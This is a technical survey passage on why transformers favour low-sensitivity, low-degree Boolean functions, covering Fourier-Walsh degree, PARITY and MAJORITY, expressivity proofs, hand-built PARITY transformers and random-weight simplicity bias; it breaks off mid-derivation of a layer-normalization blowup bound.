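# Transformer bias toward low-degree functions and the gap between expressivity and learnability

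## Boolean functions, sensitivity, degree, and the difference between representing and learning

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols, mixes information between positions over several layers, and produces an output. Nearly all current large language models are transformers. Theoretical researchers study which functions transformers can compute and which of those they learn from examples. Much of this work uses strings of bits as inputs, because mathematicians already have exact measures of how complicated a function of bits is, and because experimenters can test a trained network on every possible input when the strings are short.

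The standard example is PARITY, the function that outputs whether the number of ones in a string of bits is even. A person can set a transformer's weights by hand so that it computes PARITY, but training rarely finds such weights. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a summary forward, learn PARITY easily and stay correct on strings longer than any in their training data. This is because they only need one bit of memory that flips at every one in the string. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) starts from this contrast between transformers and recurrent networks.

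But transformers learn some functions better than recurrent networks do. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, trained both kinds of network on functions that depend on only a few bits of the string. Transformers generalized almost perfectly even when some of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs, a common recurrent design, overfitted and did poorly on new strings. So the two architectures favour different functions, and we need a way to measure functions to describe the difference.

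### Sensitivity

A Boolean function assigns one of two outputs to each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. There are therefore 256 Boolean functions of three bits, and the number for ten bits has more than 300 digits. Writing 0 as +1 and 1 as −1 is convenient because PARITY is then the product of all the bits. Swapping the two signs would change some signs in the formulas below but would not change any of the measures.

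A few other functions come up often. MAJORITY returns the more common value among the bits, with n odd to avoid ties. FIRST returns the first bit. A k-sparse function depends on only k of the n bits, and a sparse parity is the product of k chosen bits.

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of single-bit flips that change the output. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2ⁿ inputs. For PARITY, every flip changes the output at every input, so the average sensitivity is n, the maximum. For FIRST, it is 1. For a function picked at random from all Boolean functions, it is near n/2, since each flip has an even chance of changing the output. Bhattamishra and colleagues divide average sensitivity by n, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output. This value is 1 for PARITY and about 1/2 for a typical random function,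 whatever the input length.

Networks put out real numbers, not just +1 and −1, so the definition needs stretching. Hahn and Rofin use

s(f, x) = ¼ Σᵢ ( f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped) )²

When the outputs are +1 and −1, changing the output gives a squared difference of 2² = 4, so the factor of 1/4 makes each change count as one.

### The Fourier-Walsh expansion and degree

The other measure comes from writing a function as a polynomial. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, proves that every function f of n bits has exactly one expansion of the form

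f(x) = Σ_S c_S · x_S

where S runs over all subsets of the n positions and x_S is the product of the bits in S (for the empty set, x_S is 1). This is the Fourier-Walsh expansion. To find the coefficient c_S, multiply f(x) by x_S and average over all inputs. Each coefficient therefore measures how well f agrees with the parity of the bits in S. Two different products x_S and x_T average to zero against each other, because at least one bit stays unpaired and is as often +1 as −1. It follows that the squared coefficients add up to the average of f², which is 1 whenever the outputs are +1 and −1.

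The degree of f is the number of bits in the largest product with a non-zero coefficient. The weight at degree k, W_k, is the sum of c_S² over all sets S of size k, and the list of these weights is the degree profile. ("Weight" in this sense has nothing to do with the weights of a network.)

One identity ties the two measures together:

average sensitivity of f = Σₖ k · W_k

This follows because flipping bit i reverses the sign of exactly those products that contain bit i. The difference f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped) is therefore twice the part of the expansion that contains bit i. Squaring this difference, dividing by 4, and averaging over inputs gives the sum of c_S² over the sets S that contain i. When these sums are added over all n bits, a set of size k is counted k times, once for each of its members.

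For a function with outputs +1 and −1, the weights sum to 1, so average sensitivity is the expected degree of a product drawn at random with probability c_S². It therefore cannot exceed the function's degree. The total weight at degree k and above is at most the average sensitivity divided by k. For example, a function of 100 bits with average sensitivity 2 has at most a tenth of its weight at degree 20 or higher.

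### Three-bit MAJORITY worked through

On three bits the expansion of MAJORITY is

f = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃) / 2

The four coefficients each have size 1/2, so each product has weight 1/4. The three single bits have a total weight of 3/4 at degree 1, and the triple product has weight 1/4 at degree 3. The identity gives an average sensitivity of 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5. Counting flips directly should give the same number.

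| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Value of the formula | Bits whose flip changes the output | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | (3 − 1)/2 = +1 | none | 0 |
| +, +, − | (1 + 1)/2 = +1 | x₁, x₂ | 2 |
| +, −, + | (1 + 1)/2 = +1 | x₁, x₃ | 2 |
| −, +, + | (1 + 1)/2 = +1 | x₂, x₃ | 2 |
| +, −, − | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 | x₂, x₃ | 2 |
| −, +, − | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 | x₁, x₃ | 2 |
| −, −, + | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 | x₁, x₂ | 2 |
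| −, −, − | (−3 + 1)/2 = −1 | none | 0 |

On the six inputs where the vote is two to one, flipping either of the two winning bits changes the result. No single flip changes the result of a unanimous vote, so the total is 12 flips over eight inputs, which averages 1.5 again.

### How degree and average sensitivity come apart

| Function of n bits | Degree | Average sensitivity | Where the weight lies |
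|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | n | n | all at degree n |
| MAJORITY (n odd) | n | about 0.8 √n | mostly at low odd degrees |
| FIRST | 1 | 1 | all at degree 1 |
| Mean of the bits | 1 | 1/n | 1/n in total, at degree 1 |
| Sparse parity of k bits | k | k | all at degree k |

PARITY and MAJORITY have the same degree, but their weight is distributed very differently across degrees. O'Donnell shows that for long strings, the weight of MAJORITY at degree 1 tends to 2/π, or about 64 percent. About 11 percent lies at degree 3 and 5 percent at degree 5, and the weight at higher odd degrees k keeps shrinking roughly as k to the power −3/2. The product of all n bits appears in the expansion, which is why the degree is n, but its share of the weight is only about 2/(πn). The degree-1 part of MAJORITY is a multiple of the sum of the bits, and the sign of that sum is MAJORITY itself, so a degree-1 polynomial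 followed by a threshold reproduces the function exactly.

This does not work for PARITY. All of its weight is on a single product, that of all n bits, so any function of lower degree with outputs +1 and −1 agrees with it on exactly half of the inputs. Even a rule that uses n − 1 of the bits does no better than random guessing.

The AND function, which is true only when all n bits are ones, is an even more extreme example. Its degree is n, but its average sensitivity is n divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, or about 0.00004 for 20 bits. High degree alone is therefore weak evidence that a function is complicated in any sense that matters for learning, although low degree does guarantee low average sensitivity. Researchers use "low-degree bias" to mean a tendency of networks to compute or learn functions with little weight on high degrees, and "low-sensitivity bias" to mean a tendency to compute or learn functions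 with low average sensitivity. The two biases are closely related because of the identity above.

Average sensitivity also doesn't show how sensitivity varies across inputs. On 101 bits, MAJORITY has an average sensitivity of about 8, but no input has sensitivity 8. About 16 percent of inputs are so nearly balanced that any of 51 single-bit flips would change the result, and the rest have sensitivity 0. FIRST has sensitivity 1 on every input. For this reason, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, work with the sensitivity profile, which records how many inputs have each sensitivity.

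### One layer of a transformer

The formulas that follow are those of Kövér and colleagues, with lighter notation. Before the first layer, the network turns the symbol at each position i into a vector yᵢ of D numbers by adding a vector for the symbol and a vector for the position. A layer then computes new vectors from the old ones. It begins with an attention score for every pair of positions,

aᵢⱼ = (K yⱼ) · (Q yᵢ)

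where the matrices K and Q, called key and query, hold weights that training adjusts. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1,

αᵢⱼ = exp(aᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(aᵢₘ)

and the layer takes the weighted average of all positions after a further matrix V, the value matrix, has transformed them:

hᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V yⱼ

This is soft attention. Some theoretical work replaces it with hard attention, which picks out one position and ignores the rest. A layer usually has several sets of K, Q and V, known as heads, and adds up their results. Next comes a small feed-forward network, applied at each position separately, whose output the layer adds to the old vector:

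dᵢ = yᵢ + M₂ ReLU(M₁ hᵢ + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The last step is layer normalization,

new yᵢ = (dᵢ − mean(dᵢ)) / √(variance(dᵢ) + ε)

with the mean and variance taken over the D entries of the vector dᵢ. After the final layer, the network multiplies the vector at the last position by one more set of weights to get a single number, and its sign (or its distance from a threshold) is the answer. Real models vary in where they normalize and in how many skip connections they have. Hahn and Rofin note that their results do not depend on the exact place, provided that normalization happens at least once. In this design every position attends to every other, as in an encoder. Language models that generate text let each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limits hold for them.

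If a single attention head's scores are all equal, each of the n positions gets weight 1/n, so the head outputs the mean of the ±1 bits, and the sign of the mean is MAJORITY. PARITY is also a function of the mean, but flipping any one bit must reverse the answer while moving the mean by only 2/n. As the string gets longer, the rest of the network has to turn a smaller difference into a full change of output.

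Layer normalization can do that magnifying, but the constant ε limits it. Take a vector with two entries, δ and −δ. With ε = 0, normalization returns 1 and −1 however small δ is. With ε = 0.00001 and δ = 0.001, it returns about 0.3 and −0.3, and these values shrink further as δ does. The factor by which normalization enlarges small differences is called the layer norm blowup, and the hand-built transformer for PARITY relies on it.

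### Four claims about what a transformer can do

To say that transformers "can" or "cannot" do PARITY may mean any of these things:

- some setting of the weights computes the function;
- weights drawn at random often compute it;
- training on examples ends at weights that compute it;
- the trained network stays correct on inputs longer than any it saw in training.

A network can express a function if some setting of its weights computes it, and proving this involves no data or training. A proof may allow different weights for each input length or require a single setting for all lengths. Kövér and colleagues also require the output to keep a fixed distance from the decision threshold, since otherwise a network might classify every string correctly but with confidence that approaches zero as strings get longer.

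Results about random weights concern a function's volume, the share of all weight settings that compute it. A large volume makes it plausible that training will find the function, but the results on volume and training differ for FIRST. Kövér and colleagues prove, for ε = 0, that randomly drawn weights almost surely fail to compute FIRST once strings are long enough. Yet Hahn and Rofin count FIRST among the functions that transformers learn well, and trained networks on it at lengths from 4 to 30. The difference may arise partly because the proof concerns very long strings. It also arises because training is not a random draw. Gradient descent easily approaches the single minimum of (w − 3)², although a random draw of w from an interval hits it with probability zero. Kövér and colleagues call functions with vanishing volume "provably unlearnable", which is a stronger claim than an argument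 from volume can support by itself. They describe their own analysis as an initial step towards linking sensitivity with what optimization finds.

Learnability here means what training finds with feasible data and computation, and it depends on how much of the function the examples determine. In one experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained on as few as 128 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings. The other 896 strings have no label, so 2⁸⁹⁶ Boolean functions fit the training data perfectly. The network's biases determine which of these it computes after training, and a perfect training score does not show that it has found the intended one. When the training strings cover all inputs, only one function fits, and the only question is whether the optimizer finds it. For PARITY on short strings, it sometimes does. At length 25, Hahn and Rofin averaged over 39 runs that had converged, which they defined as a mean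 squared error of at most 0.001 on evaluation strings. The claim that training rarely finds PARITY is therefore too strong for a short, fixed length, but it becomes more accurate as the strings grow.

Length generalization, which means giving correct answers on inputs longer than those in training, is a further requirement. Examples of up to 25 bits do not determine the outputs on strings of 50 bits, so a network can learn weights that are right on every string of the training lengths but wrong on longer ones. According to the experiments that Hahn and Rofin cite, transformers trained on MAJORITY generalize well to longer strings, but those trained on PARITY do not, although weights that would work at every length exist.

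## What transformers can represent, and why that mispredicts what they learn

Researchers have proved both that transformers can compute PARITY and that they cannot, under different assumptions about attention, layer normalization, and how large the numbers inside the network may grow.

### Hard attention

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no transformer with hard attention, in which each head reads only the position with the highest score, can compute PARITY at all input lengths. The proof fixes the values of an arbitrarily small share of the bits so that the output depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. This bound does not grow with input length, so on long strings most of the free bits have no effect on the output. Flipping one of these bits changes the parity but not the output, so the network is wrong on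 half of the strings with the fixed values.

Hahn chooses the bits to fix one layer at a time. A head attends only to its highest-scoring position, so fixing the bits at a few high-scoring positions is enough to keep it attending to those positions, whatever the free bits are. A probabilistic argument shows that fixing a small share of the bits can do this for all the heads in the first layer at once. Each of the layer's output vectors then depends on a bounded number of free bits, so Hahn removes the layer, treats its outputs as the new inputs, and repeats the argument on the next layer.

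This proof holds for weights of any size and for any numerical precision. It does not apply to functions whose output can be determined by a few input bits. For example, a hard-attention transformer can compute AND with one head that attends to any zero in the input, because a single zero makes the output zero.

Later work describes the limit in terms of circuits, which are loop-free networks of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) argues that circuits suit transformers because both process the whole input in a fixed number of parallel stages. AC0 is the class of functions that AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with n. AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved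 in the early 1980s that PARITY is outside AC0, and MAJORITY is outside it too. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) strengthened Hahn's result by showing that hard-attention transformers can compute only functions in AC0.

If we read the AC0 bound as a prediction about real networks, it holds for PARITY but fails for MAJORITY. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, compute MAJORITY with the single averaging head described earlier, setting its query and key weights to zero. Hard attention cannot take this average because it reads only one position. They also trained one-layer transformers on MAJORITY and found that the models learned it.

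### Soft attention and the O(1/n) bound

For soft attention, Hahn proved a weaker limit. Flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n, which mathematicians write as O(1/n). The reason lies in the softmax average. Suppose that every attention score lies between −A and A. A position gets the largest possible share of attention when its own score is A and all the others are −A, so every attention weight satisfies

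α ≤ exp(A) / (exp(A) + (n − 1) exp(−A)) ≤ exp(2A) / (n − 1)

If A stays fixed, this limit shrinks like 1/n.

Flipping bit i changes only the vector at position i before the first layer. At any other position j, the head's output is an average in which position i has a weight of order 1/n, so the average moves by order 1/n. The flip also changes the score of position i, which shifts the other attention weights, but this score affects only one of the n terms in the softmax sum, so the total shift is also of order 1/n. The feed-forward network then increases differences by at most a constant factor.

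After one layer, the vector at position i has changed by a constant amount and every other vector by O(1/n). In the next layer, position j averages one vector with a large change but a tiny weight, and n − 1 vectors with tiny changes whose weights add up to at most 1, so the result again changes by O(1/n). The same argument applies to every layer, and the constants stay bounded because the number of layers is fixed. Hahn's networks produce their output at an end marker, which is never the flipped bit, so the bound holds whichever bit of the string is flipped.

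Flipping any one bit of a string changes its parity. On long strings, the network must give nearly the same output before and after the flip, so its confidence on PARITY approaches that of a coin toss. Its answers can still be correct, because the output may fall on the right side of the threshold by a margin that shrinks with n. Hahn explains that a comparable limit on accuracy would be very hard to prove, because showing that soft-attention transformers cannot evaluate Boolean formulas with perfect accuracy would settle a long-open problem in complexity theory.

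In practice, the bound also limits attention only weakly unless n is much larger than exp(2A). With 1,000 positions, one position can get at most 0.7 percent of the attention when A = 1, but up to 52 percent when A = 3.5. Hahn notes that for any maximum length, there is a transformer that computes PARITY perfectly up to that length. The proof rules out doing so at all lengths with a fixed number of layers and heads and bounded weights.

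### Circuits with majority gates

The class TC0 adds gates that compute MAJORITY to the circuits of AC0. These circuits can compute PARITY in a few steps. Let k be the number of ones in a string of length n. A majority gate with some constant inputs can test whether k is at least a given m, and a circuit can run this test for every m from 1 to n in parallel. The string passes one more odd-numbered test than even-numbered tests if k is odd, and equally many of each if k is even. A final majority gate, with NOT gates on the even-numbered tests, detects the difference.

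Soft-attention transformers also lie within TC0 if they store numbers with limited precision, typically a number of digits that grows like log n. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic* (2025) attributes this result to Merrill and Sabharwal, who translated a transformer's operations into first-order logic with majority. Formulas in this logic can contain conditions of the form "for most positions i, the following holds". *Average-Hard Attention Transformers are Constant-Depth Uniform Threshold Circuits* (Strobl, 2023) proves the same bound for a variant of hard attention that averages all positions tied for the highest score.

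Because TC0 is an upper bound, it leaves PARITY open. It permits a transformer for PARITY but doesn't supply one.

### A hand-built transformer for PARITY

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, supplied one, with two layers and two heads per layer. In this construction bits are 0 and 1, a start marker occupies position 0, and n counts the marker along with the bits. The network gives its answer at the marker, and works as follows:

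1. The positional encoding gives each position i the number i/n and a second number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.
2. A first-layer head with equal scores averages over all positions. It obtains k/n, the share of ones, and 1/n, the share of positions that hold the marker, and passes both to every position.
3. The feed-forward network at each position compares i with k by computing ( max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1) ) / n. This equals 1/n when i = k and 0 otherwise, so it puts a mark on position k alone.
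4. In the second layer, one head attends more to odd positions and the other more to even positions. Both average the marks, and the network subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is positive if position k is odd and negative if it is even.

With the marker, the string 10110 has length n = 6 and contains k = 3 ones. The first head computes 3/6, the feed-forward networks mark position 3, and because 3 is odd, the final difference is positive. The network uses the count as a position and checks whether that position is odd, without ever adding bits modulo 2.

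For even n, the output is

s = ± 2 tanh(c) / n²

where the constant c sets how strongly the two heads prefer their own positions. With c = 1, s is about 0.04 for the string above and about 0.0000015 when n = 1,000. The sign is always right, and when Chiang and Cholak implemented the network, it classified strings of up to 1,000 symbols perfectly. But its confidence falls towards that of a coin toss as strings get longer, as Hahn's bound requires.

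Layer normalization restores the margin. Chiang and Cholak store every number together with its negative, so the mean is always zero and normalization only rescales the vector. An added layer reduces the final vector to s, −s and zeros, and normalization with ε = 0 then magnifies s to a fixed size, as in the earlier example with δ and −δ. The size of the output no longer depends on n, and multiplying it by one more weight can make the prediction as confident as desired. Hahn's bound does not apply because it assumes that each step stretches small differences by at most a constant factor, and normalization with ε = 0 has no such limit.

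However, all the implementations that Chiang and Cholak knew of use a positive ε, which brings the bound back with larger constants. In their measurements, layer normalization with positive ε made the network more confident, but its confidence still fell as strings got longer. The construction is accurate without layer normalization and needs it only for its margin.

Chiang and Cholak then tried to train transformers on PARITY, with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as in their construction. Training failed in this setting and in the many others they tried.

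To see why their solution would be hard to find, they took the finished network with ε = 0 and varied the single weight that computes k/n. The network is perfect when this weight has its correct value of 1, but the error oscillates rapidly on either side. For example, on a string with 100 ones, raising the weight from 1 to 1.01 moves the mark from position 100 to position 101, which reverses the answer. At 1.02 the answer is right again. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the error, which here gives almost no information about where the solution is.

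This test covers one weight of one construction, so it cannot show that every transformer for PARITY is this fragile.

### PARITY without layer normalization

Chiang and Cholak's number i/n depends on the length of the string, which they acknowledge is not standard. Yang, Watson and colleagues accept this kind of dependence in *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built constructions, but they ask that authors state how hard the encoding is to compute, since an unrestricted encoding could contain answers to problems that no computer can solve.

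*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) removes both this dependence and layer normalization, using a four-layer transformer with soft attention that works whether or not positions can attend to later ones. Earlier constructions lacked at least one of these features. Kozachinskiy and Steifer's three-layer network from 2025 needed every position to attend to the whole string and had no bound on how fast its positional encoding grows. The two-layer construction of Yang and colleagues used hard attention and layer normalization with ε = 0.

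The new network also uses the count as an address, but must do so without i/n. It works at the last position of the string, whose encoding determines n.

- A head gives each one a weight of 1 and each zero a weight of α/n, for a small constant α. Its average, up to a factor of 10, is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ = α(1/k − 1/n). This number encodes k, but for large k it hardly changes from one count to the next.
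- The next layer uses this number as an exponent. It gives position i a weight proportional to i raised to a power between 5 and 10, and averages i¹⁰ with these weights. The result is roughly n¹⁰ times a function of ρ, so the small differences between counts become large.
- The third layer combines the result with further positional terms to make attention scores that peak at i = k. The gap to every other position is of order n⁶, so the softmax puts nearly all the attention on position k. The head averages a number that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones, and on long strings its output is within 0.1 of the correct one.

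These steps work only if the string has at least one 1 and the fraction of 1s is below a certain limit. For other strings, the network splits the input into an even number of interleaved parts, adds a 1 to each part, and computes the parities in parallel. The added 1s cancel because there is an even number of them. This is why the network needs a fourth layer.

The output stays close to +1 or −1 at every length. This doesn't contradict Hahn's bound for transformers without layer normalization, because the network meets only some of Hahn's assumptions. It has a fixed number of layers, soft attention, and feed-forward networks that stretch differences by at most a constant factor, but its positional encodings are unbounded. Hahn's A depends on the size of these encodings, which contain terms such as i¹⁰, so A grows polynomially with n. The limit on each attention weight, exp(2A)/(n − 1), then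 rises far above 1, so it doesn't constrain the weights, which can never exceed 1.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues point out that the network can be implemented at practical lengths because the growth is polynomial. Still, i¹⁰ is 10³⁰ at position 1,000, while the original transformer encoded positions with sines and cosines between −1 and 1. The paper reports no training experiments, and nothing in it suggests that training would produce such weights.

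The same paper contains another impossibility result. A transformer with one layer, one head and no layer normalization can only compute functions whose average sensitivity is of order √n or lower, regardless of the size of its positional encodings. PARITY has average sensitivity n, so no such transformer can compute it for every input length. Unlike Hahn's result, this one limits the transformer's answers themselves, regardless of confidence.

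The proof fixes the last bit, so that the position giving the answer is the same for all inputs. In a single layer, every other position's contribution depends only on its own bit. Each entry of the head's output is therefore a fraction whose numerator and denominator are weighted sums of the bits plus a constant, and all entries share a denominator. The feed-forward network and the final decision amount to a fixed number of tests on these fractions, and multiplying each test through by the denominator turns it into a linear inequality in the bits.

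The strings are the corners of an n-dimensional cube, single-bit flips are its edges, and each inequality defines a hyperplane that cuts the cube. O'Neil proved in 1971 that a hyperplane cuts at most on the order of √n · 2ⁿ of the cube's n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges. A flip changes the output only if one of the hyperplanes cuts its edge, which gives the bound. MAJORITY reaches the bound, so it cannot be lowered.

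The argument doesn't extend to two heads, because their denominators differ and multiplying them out produces products of sums instead of linear inequalities. Whether one layer with several heads can compute PARITY is still an open question.

### Theories that predict too much and too little

Hahn and Rofin draw two conclusions from this literature. One is that theories generous enough to describe soft attention overpredict what transformers learn, because they make PARITY easy. This applies to circuits with majority gates, to first-order logic with majority, and to RASP, a programming language by Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav whose operations imitate those of a transformer. (Chiang and Cholak caution that a RASP program does not by itself prove that a real transformer exists, since RASP assumes attention that is exactly uniform over a chosen set of positions and does not translate its other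 operations into feed-forward networks.)

Hahn and Rofin show how easy PARITY is in these systems with a rule that needs only two nested majorities. A one is "late" if more than half of the string's ones are at or before it. The number of ones is odd exactly when more than half of them are late. With four ones, only the third and fourth are late, which is exactly half, so the count is even. With five ones, the third, fourth and fifth are late, which is more than half, so the count is odd.

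They also conclude that the O(1/n) bound underpredicts what transformers learn. It correctly predicts that PARITY is hard, but it predicts that FIRST is just as hard, because flipping the first bit reverses the answer in both. Yet transformers learn FIRST and other sparse functions well.

In experiments on FIRST, Chiang and Cholak found that the bound does affect generalization to longer strings. They trained transformers on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300 and tested them on strings of length 1,000. The transformers learned FIRST at the training length but made errors on the longer strings, and those trained on length 10 did hardly better than guessing.

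A simple model explains the errors. Suppose a head gives the first position a score of c and every other position a score of 0. In the softmax average, the first bit counts exp(c) times as much as any other bit, but there are about n others. The first bit is sure to determine the result only if exp(c) exceeds their number, which means c must be greater than about log n. Training on strings of length 10 does not require c to exceed about log 10, so on 1,000 bits the others can outweigh the first.

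Chiang and Cholak's remedy is to multiply all attention scores by log n. A score of c = 1 then becomes log n, so the first bit counts n times as much as any other and outweighs the rest combined at every length. In Hahn's bound, A now grows like log n, so exp(2A) grows like n² and the limit on attention weights no longer shrinks. With this change, transformers trained on any of the four lengths classified the long strings perfectly.

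The change also helped on a real task, English-to-Vietnamese translation. When Chiang and Cholak trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, it raised the score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences had the same range of lengths, scaling made no significant difference.

Scaling by log n does not do the same for PARITY. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head can give one bit a large weight only by taking weight away from the others, and PARITY depends on every bit. Hahn and Rofin's theorems on sharpness, covered in a later section, confirm that scaling in the input layer does not remove the difficulty.

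| | FIRST | MAJORITY | PARITY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention (within AC0) | possible | impossible | impossible |
| Soft attention with bounded scores, no layer normalization | confidence vanishes | confidence vanishes near ties | confidence vanishes |
| RASP, majority gates, first-order logic with majority | possible | possible | possible |
| Outcome of training | learned, but errors on much longer strings unless scores grow with log n | learned, also on longer strings | rarely found except at short lengths, and fails on longer strings |

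None of the three theories matches the last row. Narrower languages such as C-RASP, which is based on counting, are attempts to come closer.

### What the proofs imply for training

An impossibility proof applies to trained weights as well as hand-set ones, but only under its own assumptions. No amount of data will make a transformer with one layer and one head compute PARITY at every length. The same network may well learn PARITY on short strings, because the theorem describes how average sensitivity grows with n but does not specify the constant factor. Hahn similarly cautions that the earlier results need not be conclusive evidence about language models in practical use.

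Chiang and Cholak's construction shows that a transformer can compute PARITY, so transformers don't fail at it because no suitable weights exist. But the construction is only one setting of the weights, and training might reach the same function with different weights or not at all. Chiang and Cholak also built a network by hand for FIRST. It needs certain values to be exactly zero at every position but the first, and they note that training from random weights is very unlikely to produce this. Training learns FIRST anyway, with other weights. So when training doesn't find a particular construction, that is weak evidence that it will fail to learn the function.

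Chiang and Cholak treat confidence as separate from expressivity and learnability. They doubt that it measures expressivity well, because it can depend on a detail as small as the value of ε.

Hahn and Rofin's rule for PARITY suggests that refining the usual theories of expressivity will not settle what transformers learn. Logics and circuit classes normally allow the result of one operation to be fed into another. Transformers easily learn both ingredients of the rule, MAJORITY and the comparison of positions, so a theory has to include them. If it also allows them to be nested, it includes PARITY. Average sensitivity differs in that nesting can raise it. Each majority has an average sensitivity of order √n, and in this rule the two multiply to give n.

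## Which functions random weights compute

Training starts from random weights, so it seems less likely to reach a function that only a tiny share of weight settings compute. Researchers estimate this share, called the function's volume, by drawing weights at random many times and checking which function each untrained network computes.

The step from untrained to trained networks needs an argument of its own, since training is not a random draw. Bhattamishra and colleagues cite evidence that training usually ends close to where it started. They also use Bayes' rule. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute the function f, and imagine a learner that keeps drawing weights until the network labels every training string correctly. If f fits the training data, this learner ends at f with probability

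P(f | data) = P(f) / P(data)

where P(data) is the total probability of all functions that fit. The learner therefore favours whichever fitting functions random weights compute most often. Real training works differently, but Bhattamishra and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Mingard and colleagues that stochastic gradient descent reaches functions with roughly these probabilities across a range of architectures and datasets.

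### Sampling transformers and LSTMs

Bhattamishra and colleagues drew weights from four distributions. Two of them, uniform between −10 and 10 and normal with standard deviation 10, produce large weights. The other two are the uniform and normal versions of Xavier initialization, a common way to set weights before training, which makes weights smaller in wider networks. For each combination of depth and width, they sampled between 75 and 1,000 networks. Most of the strings had 20 bits, but they also tried lengths from 5 to 200. They measured average sensitivity divided by length, which is about 1/2 for a typical Boolean function. For lengths above 10, they estimated it from 10,000 random strings.

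With large weights, most transformers had very low sensitivity, while LSTMs were spread over much higher values, though still below 1/2. With Xavier initialization, both architectures had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. The difference therefore depends on how the weights are drawn, and it is smallest for the distributions from which training usually starts.

More layers made high sensitivity more likely, but even 12-layer transformers were far more concentrated at low sensitivity than one-layer recurrent networks. Sensitivity fell in transformers as width and string length increased, whereas in LSTMs it did not fall much with width and stayed high up to length 200.

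The result does not seem to depend on the choice of measure. On 7-bit strings, Bhattamishra and colleagues also computed the size of the shortest Boolean expression for each network's function and the share of strings with sensitivity above zero. Both measures correlated with average sensitivity.

They also counted how often random networks computed PARITY on 5-bit strings. Drawing uniformly from all Boolean functions of 5 bits would produce PARITY less than once in two billion draws. Among 10 million small LSTMs with uniform weights, about one in 30,000 computed it. None of 10 million transformers did, so their true rate is probably below about 3 in 10 million, at least 100 times lower than the LSTMs' rate. The sample is too small to show whether transformers compute PARITY more or less often than a uniform draw from all functions would produce it.

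Bhattamishra and colleagues noticed that the attention weights in random transformers looked like hard attention, which may explain the low sensitivity, though they do not claim to know the cause. Hard-attention transformers compute only functions in AC0, and these have low average sensitivity. This explanation suits large weights, which produce large attention scores that push the softmax towards a single position. With small weights, attention spreads over all positions and each bit gets about 1/n of it, which also limits the effect of flipping one bit.

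### Which parts of the architecture set the bias

These networks are untrained, so gradient descent cannot be the source of their bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether every neural network has such a bias or whether it comes from particular components. They mostly used simple feed-forward networks with two real numbers as input. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a 64 × 64 grid of points, and treated the outputs as a greyscale image. They measured the image's complexity by the frequencies of its component waves, the order of its component polynomials, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

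Networks with ReLU produced simple images at every depth and weight size tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian functions instead of ReLU, complexity rose sharply with depth and with larger weights. Layer normalization removed the effect of weight size, and skip connections kept complexity low at any depth. Multiplying internal values with one another, as attention does, raised complexity. Width did not affect complexity, although it did in the transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues studied.

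Teney and colleagues also built a network whose weights directly set the strength of each wave, so that random weights favour no frequency. Its untrained outputs looked like white noise. After training on part of an image, the network reproduced the training pixels perfectly but predicted essentially random values for the rest. This shows that not all neural networks have a simplicity bias and that gradient descent does not create one by itself.

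Their evidence for transformers comes from GPT-2. They gave it random weights and a random first token, had it generate 100 tokens by always choosing the most probable one, and measured the sequence's complexity by how well it compressed. Averaged over 1,000 sequences, the standard architecture produced fairly simple text. Changing the activation function to ReLU made the sequences simpler, while changing it to tanh or sine, or increasing the scaling factor in layer normalization, made them more complex. These results match those for the feed-forward networks, which suggests that transformers inherit the bias from their components. But compressibility is only indirect evidence of low sensitivity, because the test doesn't compare outputs on neighbouring inputs.

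Layer normalization makes high sensitivity possible in the hand-built transformer for PARITY by magnifying tiny differences, yet it helps keep complexity low in random networks. These effects are compatible because strong magnification requires a vector whose entries are almost equal, and random weights almost never produce one.

### A theorem about almost every transformer

Kövér and colleagues prove this observation. They draw all the weights uniformly from a bounded region but hold the symbol and position vectors fixed. Outputs must again stay a fixed distance ξ from the decision threshold.

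At each position, layer normalization multiplies differences by 1/√(variance + ε). For each layer, Kövér and colleagues take the largest such factor over all positions and add 1. The product of these numbers over the L layers is the blowup B(x) of the string x. If x′ is x with one bit flipped, then

change in the final vector ≤ C · B(x) · B(x′) / n

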